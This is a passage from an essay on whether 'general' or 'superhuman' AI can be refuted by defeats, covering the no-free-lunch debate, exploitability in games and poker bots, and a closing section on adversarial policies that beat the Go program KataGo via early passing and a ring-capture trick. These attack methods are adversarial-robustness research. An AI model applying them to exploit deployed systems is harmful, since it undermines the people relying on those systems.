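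Goldfeder and colleagues base their main argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four digits, and every set of three opening digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. The program is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16, whatever rule it follows. It does better than chance only if some sequences are more common than others and its rule suits the common ones. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

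They conclude that people are specialists too. Evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is not good at chess by the standard of ordinary chess programs. If this view is right, there are no general intelligences, so premise 4 of the argument from defeat applies to nothing.

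The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis answered LeCun by saying he was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

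Both sides are partly right, and Chollet had already suggested how to reconcile them. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and the vast majority of these have no pattern, unlike the problems that arise in our universe. Chollet agrees that people are highly specialised relative to all conceivable tasks. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest. He therefore treats generality as a matter of degree, relative to a stated range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it is an ordinary use of the word, as when a hospital is called general because it treats many kinds of illness.

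Carlsen's losses to specialised chess programs show only his level at one task. The new proposal also faces the problem of choosing a range of tasks, because speed of learning has to be averaged over some set of them. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside human reach to those with "utility", which they don't define. Their standard is also demanding in contests, because a system would not be superhuman adaptable intelligence if people could still beat it at some game after it had had every chance to practise.

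### Three kinds of changing environment

People call three kinds of environment dynamic. Some are only new to the system, like an unfamiliar maze whose walls stay in place. Others have rules that change over time whatever the system does, as the weather changes with the seasons. Others contain agents that respond to what the system does.

A guessing game shows how much the difference matters. In each round, a hider puts a coin in one hand and a guesser names a hand. In the fixed version, the hider picks the left hand at random 70% of the time. In the drifting version, the favored hand switches every 100 rounds. In the responsive version, the hider has worked out the guesser's method and exploits it. The table gives the share of correct guesses for three methods.

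| Guesser's method | Fixed habit | Habit that switches | Hider who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say left | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Name the hand that held the coin more often in the last 21 rounds | 69% | 65% | 0% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always saying left is the best possible method against the hider's fixed habit, although it ignores experience. A developer who knew the habit could build this method into the guesser, which would then look very skilled. But once the hider notices and always puts the coin in the right hand, the same method never wins again.

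The guesser that keeps count does nearly as well against the fixed habit, and it recovers soon after each switch. It still scores nothing against a hider who knows its method, since the hider can keep the same count and use the other hand. So learning from experience is enough to handle drift but may not work against an opponent. By Wang's definition, this guesser keeps adapting throughout, even when it scores nothing, because it keeps revising its guesses based on what has happened. Crosby and Shevlin's complaint about ignoring success applies rather strongly here.

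Guessing by coin toss is safe against every hider but involves no learning, so a system can be hard to beat without being adaptive. Tossing a coin also gives up the 20 percentage points that a guesser could gain by exploiting a hider's habit. A really good guesser would exploit such habits, notice when someone is exploiting its own, and then become unpredictable. A test cannot show whether a system can do all of this unless someone in the test responds to the system.

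OpenAI Five faced this kind of responsive environment when the public got access to it. Its years of practice had not prepared it for people who were free to look for its weaknesses.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can still change its behaviour in response to its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If the window contains a record of the guessing game in which the coin is usually in the left hand, the model may start saying left. People disagree about whether this is adaptation or just the use of an ability the model already had.

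The guesser that counts 21 rounds never changes its rule, yet its guesses follow the coin from one hand to the other. It adapts because it improves through experience after its design is finished, and by the same reasoning the model adapts too. Wang's definition seems to allow this, because it requires only that the changes happen within the system's lifetime and depend on its past experience.

Chollet's framework is harder to apply. He separates an intelligent system, which updates itself as it practises, from a skill program, which is a frozen copy of the system's ability at one task at one moment. A skill program can have a working memory and cope with some novelty within its task. A model with fixed weights looks like a skill program whose working memory is the context window. But Chollet also says that a program that writes another program to solve a new puzzle would be an intelligent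 system. A frontier model that reads the rules of an unfamiliar game and writes code to play it does much the same.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that a person still has to choose the prompt, so the person does part of the adapting. Kriuk adds that a model cannot change its own structure, so a huge neural network remains one even when a decision tree would suit the problem. The objection about prompts has some force for a chatbot and less for an agent that writes its own notes and decides what to try next. The objection about structure seems too strong. People don't need to change their own structure to do a sum, and a model that can write and run a decision tree has little need to become one.

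A more serious limitation is that the learning does not last. The model begins each conversation with the same weights, so a trick that beat it in one will probably beat it in the next unless the harness carries its notes over. This is largely why *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Notes help, but reading about past games is not the same as having become a better player.

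Researchers on continual learning want systems whose weights keep changing as they are used. Their best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses much of what it knew when it trains on something new. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though his company depends on curing it.

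Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he thinks they still cannot learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

*An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that suggests some progress in adaptation. A model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures on mathematics problems, found an internal pattern that separated the answers it had finished from those that had run out of space, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and a second, independent editing session also produced an improvement. The change is lasting, and the model made it without ordinary training. However, the gain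 may come largely from finishing more answers, which is much easier than learning how a particular opponent thinks.

### Other agents as part of the definition

If responsive environments are so different, perhaps a definition of general intelligence should mention other agents. Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, including some that contain opponents, but it does not single them out. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) point out in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that environments with opponents have a combined probability of almost zero on most reference machines, because a program that simulates other minds is very long.

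They think this leaves out much of what is distinctive about human intelligence. In one comparison, chimpanzees and human children had similar abilities in reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others. Another, more practical worry was that people and simple learning programs got similar scores on a test based on randomly generated environments, possibly because the environments contained hardly any social behaviour.

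The problem hardly arises if the range is limited to human tasks, as Chollet proposes, because people spend much of their lives dealing with other people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on humans and could also be used for agents far more intelligent than humans. They proposed the Darwin–Wallace distribution, which makes able opponents common by letting weaker agents die out, as in natural selection.

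The construction begins with an environment μ and *m* agents, π₁ to π_m, all of which have the same "body", meaning the same possible actions and observations. The starting probability of the whole group is

p(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) · 2^(−K(π₁)) · … · 2^(−K(π_m))

Simple environments and simple agents therefore predominate at first. The agents then act and collect rewards between −1 and 1. After each step, an agent whose average reward so far is *R* dies with probability

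d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the highest possible average has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and an agent with the lowest has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one, so that agents survive by coping with one another and not by getting used to one place. There is no mutation or breeding. After *i* steps, the surviving mixture of agents gives the Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree *i*, and the higher the degree, the more capable the company.

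An agent's intelligence is then its average performance among those other agents. Losing to a clever opponent hardly affects an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it could lower this one a great deal. How much depends on the degree, the number of agents, the constants and two reference machines, all of which someone still has to choose.

Nobody can compute the distribution exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest approximating it with a series of tests. Agents that do well in one round populate the next. A highly intelligent agent might do badly in an early round among unintelligent agents, so they suggest that it could re-enter later.

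They also describe a predator trying to predict where its prey will go, while the prey tries to predict the predator. The better predictor wins. If both can learn any computable pattern, each has to predict a predictor as powerful as itself, and some of their decisions would take forever. The simpler lesson for the argument from defeat is that no definition can sensibly require an agent to outpredict every possible opponent, because if two such agents met, at least one would fail.

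### Learners among other learners

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, examined what happens when other agents join a test. Their environments had nine cells with one-way links between them. Two special agents, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind it and Evil left negative ones. Each reward halved at every step until an agent entered the cell and took it. Agents in the same cell shared the reward.

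The experiment compared six agents. An "oracle" knew where Good would go next. A "trivial follower" moved to Good's cell if Good was next to it, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil. A third agent moved entirely at random. The other three (Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning) were standard reinforcement learners, which keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Each result is an average over 100 environments.

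| Agents present | Steps | Average reward of the learners |
|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's, which was a little over 0.5 |
| All six, competing | 10,000 | About the same as the random agent's |
| Three learners and the random agent, competing | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners, competing | 100,000 | Nearly 0.2 for two of them, about 0.1 for QV-learning |

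Superior opponents alone do not seem to explain the learners' collapse among six agents. The trivial follower still collected a fair amount of reward in the same group, so the oracle had not taken everything. The learners also still did badly without the oracle and the follower, when the only other agent was one that moved at random.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the tables. Each extra agent can be in any of nine cells, so it multiplies the number of possible situations by up to nine, and five extra agents multiply it by up to 59,049. A learner that treats every situation as a separate entry has to learn nearly all of them from scratch. The learners failed because they lacked what Chollet calls local generalisation. They were not outwitted, since an agent with no intelligence at all was enough to make them fail.

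The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because the learners had ten times as many steps once the random agent was gone. Sharing also lowers the scores, since three agents that divide the rewards evenly can each get at most a third. The learners also kept changing their behaviour, so each faced an environment that was changing as well as larger. The experiments do not separate these causes.

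Cooperation helped little. When all the agents received the group's average reward, the three learners and the random agent did worse than when competing, apparently because a learner could no longer tell whether its own action or another agent's had earned the reward. Without the random agent, and again with 100,000 steps, the learners did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA gained the most. When two Q-learners competed against two SARSA learners, the teams did about equally well, but in each team one agent averaged around 0.13 and its partner stayed close to zero.

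These results suggest caution about testing for general intelligence by adding opponents. An agent may score low among other agents because of crowding, noise or unclear rewards, even if its opponents have no skill. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues guessed that people would cope with the same crowded environments and that this would reveal a real difference between people and simple learners, but they did not run that comparison.

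## What it means to be outwitted

Outwitting a player means winning by anticipating what that player will do. By this definition, the three simple learners were not outwitted when they did badly in a crowd, because none of the other agents had worked out how they behaved. Game theory can measure how vulnerable a strategy is to being outwitted, at least in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

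### Best response and exploitability

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, give the standard definitions. A strategy σ sets the probability of each action in every situation that a player can tell apart from others. Let u(σ, τ) be the average payoff to a player who follows σ when the opponent follows τ. The best response to σ, written b(σ), is the opponent's strategy that makes this payoff as low as possible. The value of the game, v, is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of σ is then

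ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

This is how much worse σ does against its worst possible opponent than an optimal strategy would do against its own.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent has three constant replies:

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
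|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

No mix of these replies does better than the best one, so always playing paper is a best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every reply wins as often as it loses.

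The definition assumes that the opponent knows the player's exact probabilities, though not the player's next choice. A real opponent has to infer those probabilities. If an opponent played paper every round against the player who chooses rock 40% of the time, the expected gain after about 280 rounds would be only twice its standard error, so many people would never notice the preference for rock.

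A strategy can be safe even when the opponent knows it, because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the notation above, the version in Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is

max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ) = v

On the left, the player announces a strategy and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. In the middle expression, the opponent announces first. The two values are equal, so a player who chooses moves with the right probabilities loses nothing by revealing those probabilities. When both players use such strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

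A player can avoid being exploited at rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, just as a coin was enough in the guessing game. The player chooses rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4, and scissors on a 5 or 6. A machine that does only this is just as safe and is obviously not intelligent, so being unexploitable at a game is not sufficient for any intelligence, let alone general intelligence.

Something similar can happen in much richer games. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes how a group of agents could be hard to exploit at the seven-player board game Diplomacy without being good at it. The agents could all play moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who deviated.

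### The price of safety

Like flipping the coin, rolling the die wins nothing on average, even against someone who always plays rock. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines this missed gain in general as what a player gives up against a weak opponent by using an equilibrium strategy instead of a best response.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much less a nearly unexploitable strategy wins than a best response does against a badly trained learning program. The strategy won only 30% of what a best response could have won in Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, and 87% in the small bluffing game Liar's Dice.

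Exploiting an opponent carries its own risk, because a best response can be highly exploitable if its model of the opponent is wrong, as *StratFormer* (2026) points out. Rock-paper-scissors shows how steep the exchange can be:

| Strategy | Average gain against the 40% rock player | Average loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.07 | 0.33 |
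| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches to constant paper to gain a tenth of a point per round from an opponent who plays rock more often than scissors can lose a whole point per round if the opponent anticipates the switch and plays scissors. A player may therefore be exploited because they were trying to exploit someone else, or avoid being exploited because they never tried. Knowing that one player was exploited and another was not doesn't alone show which is better at reading opponents.

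### Games where any flaw counts as total

Exploitability is a blunt measure in chess and Go, which have no hidden cards or dice. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because each loses every game to its best response, even though the first is plainly the better player.

One proposal is to measure how hard it is to learn the winning reply. The method freezes the program under test and trains a second one, which combines search with a neural network, solely to beat it. The amount of training needed gives some indication of the frozen program's strength.

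Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own AlphaZero-style chess and Go programs. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of the program but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. The later versions may still have had weaknesses because, as the researchers note, an attacker that never wins a game gets no hint about how to win.

In Go, the attacker found a way to win regardless of how much search the defender was allowed, although more search made the method take longer to learn. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The defender had predicted a win with high confidence. It would have won under human conventions, because people remove "dead" stones that could not escape capture. The computer scoring left those stones on the board, so the attacker won. The defender made a real error about how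 the game would be scored, but that is a much narrower failure than being bad at Go.

### Contests without a single order of strength

Rock-paper-scissors is also the simplest non-transitive contest, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet paper beats rock. If three people each always play a different option, a match between any two of them doesn't show who is the better player. A tournament doesn't show this either, because the result depends on who enters. The paper player wins ten of eleven matches against ten rock players and one scissors player, but loses ten of eleven against ten scissors players and one rock player.

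Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that serious games are partly like rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one move and loses to another. Games that people enjoy reward practice, so better players mostly beat worse ones. But these games also allow different styles, and players of about equal skill can have lopsided results because one style counters another. For example, some openings in chess and Go do well against particular other openings without being better in general.

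The proposed picture is a spinning top standing upright. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how much strategies at that skill level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at its upper tip because skill decides most games close to perfect play. It is also narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything.

They also prove that the cycles can be enormous. In their proof, each strategy in a huge set of Go strategies has its own number. Each player begins by filling its own half of the board, and the order in which it places its stones encodes its number. The 180 points can be filled in more than 2^1000 different orders. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table of winners, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one giant cycle, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.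 The same argument works for noughts and crosses with 47 strategies.

No one would play Go like this, so the proof shows what the rules permit but is little evidence of how good players play. To study that, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, mostly by playing around a thousand versions of standard search programs against one another, including some designed to lose. The results had the predicted shape, with most cycles at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 records of people playing Chinese chess online.

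This gives critics some support. If cycles are rare near perfect play, a top program that loses repeatedly to a much weaker player is probably further from perfect play than its record suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues think learning programs are especially prone to this problem. Training that rewards beating a given set of opponents can produce a strategy that beats them but is weak against everyone else. They cite the strategies that people found for beating OpenAI Five as an example.

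When A beats B in a single match, A may be the stronger player or may simply have a style that suits this opponent. Telling which is true requires results against a variety of opponents, and even those may leave out the one opponent who matters.

### Average and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is how well it does against the opponents it actually meets, and its worst-case strength is how well it does against a best response, the strategy that scores highest against it. Poker researchers have compared the two more thoroughly than anyone else, because predictable players lose heavily in a game with bluffing.

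Their main test has been heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players can bet any amount they have. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that takes less computation, called the local best response. It starts by treating all the hands the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each bet, it updates these estimates using the opponent's known betting probabilities. It then makes whichever bet would be best if neither side bet again. This is a legal way to play, so its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

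They applied it to programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. These programs group similar hands together, consider only a few bet sizes, and solve the much smaller game that results. The results are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A professional hopes to win about 50 units per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The top three programs in the 2016 competition were within 24 units of one another in their matches.

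| Player | Loss per hand to a local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Always folding | 750 |
| DeepStack (2016) | No loss found |

The competition programs would have lost far less to this opponent by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the three, but it had finished behind Slumbot in the 2016 competition. Most of the losses came from grouping hands, which made the programs treat different cards as the same.

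*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the last program in the table. The program works out a fresh strategy at each decision, using the actual cards and bets, with a neural network to estimate how the rest of the hand will go. It had already beaten 33 professionals over 44,852 hands, winning an average of 492 units per hand, about ten times what a professional considers a good margin. The local best response also lost heavily to it.

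DeepStack may still have a serious weakness that the local best response did not find. Lisý and Bowling had also tested a program that did not group hands together. When the local best response could make only the four kinds of move that this program itself considered, it lost 536 units per hand, although a full best response with the same moves would have won 90. When the local best response had more bet sizes to choose from, it won 2,403. Moravčík and colleagues accept that the method may have missed flaws in DeepStack, and say that either DeepStack is much less exploitable or finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated search.

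The professionals' losses don't settle the matter either. Most of them played 3,000 hands or fewer and, unlike the local best response, they could not see the program's probabilities. In 2008 the program Polaris beat professionals at the simpler, fixed-bet form of the game. Johanson and colleagues did not work out how to compute the exploitability of serious strategies for that game until 2011. They tested more than three dozen strategies and found that the less exploitable ones did not always do better in tournaments.

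More recent studies have found the same gap in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes a program for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that looks ahead before it moves. One version won 50.5% of its games against the reigning champion program, ByteRL, which does not look ahead, so the two seemed evenly matched. Rubin then trained attackers to beat each of them. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against a version of the new program.

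The comparison is slightly imperfect because each defender faced only one attack, and the new program knew the opponent's deck during the attacks but not in the even match. It also considered fewer possible hidden hands during the attack in question. Still, a difference of 28 points is large, and nothing in the even match suggested it.

*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) reports a weaker case from Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. The paper compares two ways of training a player and finds no difference in head-to-head win rates. But against opponents trained to exploit them, players trained one way lost an average of 0.168, summed over the two seats, while players trained the other way lost 0.356. The ranges across training runs were wide and overlapped, so this difference could be partly chance. Holeček and Lisý trust the losses to exploiting opponents more than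 the win rates, because a head-to-head match shows strength against only one opponent.

An agent can be exploitable largely because it is predictable, as competitive Pokémon shows. The agent in *PokaiTrainer* (2026) calculates a probability for each available action. If it always takes the most probable one, an opponent who knows this gains 0.117 per decision on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it chooses at random according to its probabilities, the gain falls to 0.0004. Both versions use the same probabilities, so almost all of the difference comes from choosing at random.

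However, random choice does not help if the probabilities are bad. The same tests included an agent with a different search method that played evenly against a set of fixed opponents. An informed opponent could exploit the agent in every mode of play, most of all when the agent chose at random. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws.

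### Efficient agents

Exploitability compares a strategy with perfect play. People who call a system stupid are usually judging it by a more modest standard, which is what they would have done themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's concept of efficiency fits this standard better. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the website Arbital, defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

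Under the epistemic half of the definition, you cannot predict in which direction an efficient agent's estimates will be wrong. The agent doesn't need to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not be able to foresee that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you had a good reason to expect that error, the agent could use the same reason to correct its estimate.

The closest familiar example is the price of heavily traded shares. Someone who claims they can repeatedly predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken, even though prices can be badly wrong and may suddenly collapse.

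An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own standards, as the best strategy you can think of. Chess programs are the usual example. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares an engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine might lose to a fairly good amateur, and a person might notice that it moves its queen too often. An ordinary player can't find such a habit in the newer engine, and if one of its moves looks bad, the player should conclude that they have misjudged the position.

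Most powerful things are not efficient in this sense. Arbital's example is a corporation whose share price jumps when it dismisses its chief executive. Many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they had no way to profit by correcting it. The corporation may still have been far more capable than any of those investors.

A person who reliably outwits a system can predict its errors, so the system is not efficient relative to that person in that domain. One win is not enough to show this, because it may be luck. The person must also be able to say what the system should have done instead. For example, someone who wins at rock-paper-scissors by always playing paper can say that the opponent should choose rock less often.

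The reverse does not hold. If the die plays against someone who always chooses rock, anyone watching can see that paper would be better. The die is therefore not efficient relative to the spectators, although none of them could outwit it.

Efficiency, unlike exploitability, is also relative. A 2015 chess engine may be efficient relative to nearly everyone and still lose to a stronger engine. And a system can stop being efficient relative to a person without changing, if the person learns its weakness from a computer.

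### How much efficiency matters

One commenter on Arbital's article objected that few arguments about powerful AI depend on its being efficient relative to people, which roughly means smarter than they are in every way. Most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter saw no sudden change in economic value or in the safety problem when people lose their last advantage. Efficiency would be enough for many of the effects people care about, but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". The main exception was how hard it would be for people to do anything useful.

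The answer in the same discussion was that efficiency plausibly results from enough cognitive power, and that assuming it helps catch bad predictions. If someone predicts that a very capable AI would pursue its goal by a certain plan, and a person can think of a better plan in five minutes, the prediction is probably wrong. According to this answer, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but an AI that is not efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it could not even play superhuman chess.

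That last point seems wrong if efficiency means efficiency relative to all people. Arbital's article says that chess programs far stronger than any human still made some moves that looked like mistakes and might have been. A program can be much stronger than everyone on average and still make an error that somebody can predict. So the commenter's objection stands, at least for the argument from defeat. A system can do most of what makes AI valuable or dangerous even if a few people know how to beat it at something.

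Another comment gives a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that such a system corrects any bias it knows about and is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the system could too, and would already have corrected it.

The proof is weak because it relies on the word "better". A system could be better than people, on average, at finding its own errors and still miss one that a person finds, just as a poker program can win on average and still have a flaw in its strategy. The proof works only if the system finds every error that any person can find, and assuming that is very close to assuming the conclusion.

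### Three claims a defeat might refute

If a program beats every professional it meets but repeatedly loses to an amateur who knows a trick, as has happened in Go, then it is not efficient, at least relative to that amateur at that game.

Whether the program is still superhuman depends on whether the word refers to average or worst-case strength. The amateur's wins hardly matter if "superhuman" means doing better than the best people against ordinary opponents, but they show that the program is not superhuman if the word means that no person can regularly beat it, as the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale requires. People who argue about whether such a program is superhuman may agree on every result and differ only on the definition.

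Being unexploitable is neither sufficient for generality, as the die shows, nor necessary for it. People are bad at choosing at random, and simple programs can predict their choices well enough to beat them at guessing games. If general intelligence required being unexploitable, people would not have it, and premise 4 would be false.

It is more reasonable to require, in line with the definitions based on adaptation, that a general intelligence change what it does when it keeps losing. Someone who chooses rock 40% of the time and loses 10 points over 100 rounds may have been unlucky. But if they have lost 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds to an opponent who only plays paper, and still choose rock 40% of the time, they have failed to learn something very simple.

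Most of the tests described here cannot detect this failure, because they hold the defender's strategy fixed while the attacker looks for a way to beat it. Rubin's attacker had 250 rounds of training, while ByteRL had no chance to learn from its losses. A person who could not change their habits would probably do very badly too.

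## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, is the best-documented case of a very strong player with a simple weakness. It is far better than any human in ordinary play, but an amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games with one trick learned from another program that loses to beginners.

### Go and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A group with two separate holes inside it is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board then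 wins.

KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, by playing against itself, and its network likewise puts out move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. Before each move it builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The search starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. Wherever it is KataGo's turn, at a position *x*, the search goes on to the next position *c* for which this sum is highest:

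V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average of the network's estimates for *c* and every position examined below it. p(c) is the probability the network gives to the move, S counts the positions examined at and below a point in the tree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with good results so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. Each new position it adds to the tree counts as one visit, and KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

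KataGo's strength depends largely on how many search visits it gets per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional with no search and overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits. At 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player, so it should win about 97% of their games.

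### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo, which stayed unchanged. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The attacker's own network was much smaller and started from random weights, partly so that it would look for weaknesses rather than simply become a better Go player.

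A program that trains against itself searches as if its opponent will choose moves the way it does. The attacker's search uses the formula above only on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network, so it accounts for KataGo's likely moves, including mistakes. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo because the attacker would have learned little from losing every game. It moved on to stronger versions as the attacker's results improved, and ended with the latest version searching 131,072 positions per move.

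The first weakness this turned up was that KataGo passed too early. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and passed. The attacker passed too and won, because computer scoring gave KataGo no credit for areas in which enemy stones were still standing. KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, and the researchers had switched off its human-style options, which counts against some people's suggestion that it was only following human custom. When the researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

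### The ring

The researchers ran the same training against the repaired KataGo and found a second, more serious attack. At 4,096 visits per move, the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a very good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, won 94% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

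One game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how the attack works. By the tenth move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage in its place. On move 20, the attacker began a small square group that looked dead, meaning unable to escape capture. KataGo's stones surrounded the group, forming a connected ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost both the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

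Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. The count stops at the end of a row of stones, but a ring has no end, so the same liberties can be counted again and again. For example, if a ring has 6 liberties and the count goes round three times, it reaches 18, and a group in serious danger looks safe. Programmers make the same mistake when their counting routine doesn't record which points it has already visited.

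Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly right. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training did almost nothing to teach the network a better method. Wang and colleagues also found evidence that the ring itself is the problem. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The score changed by at most one point and the best move stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

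More search helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, and in eight of them it found a winning move at 500,000. But the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it may have to look ahead almost to the capture before the error shows. Attackers trained against deeper search learned to set traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

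### Other programs, other players

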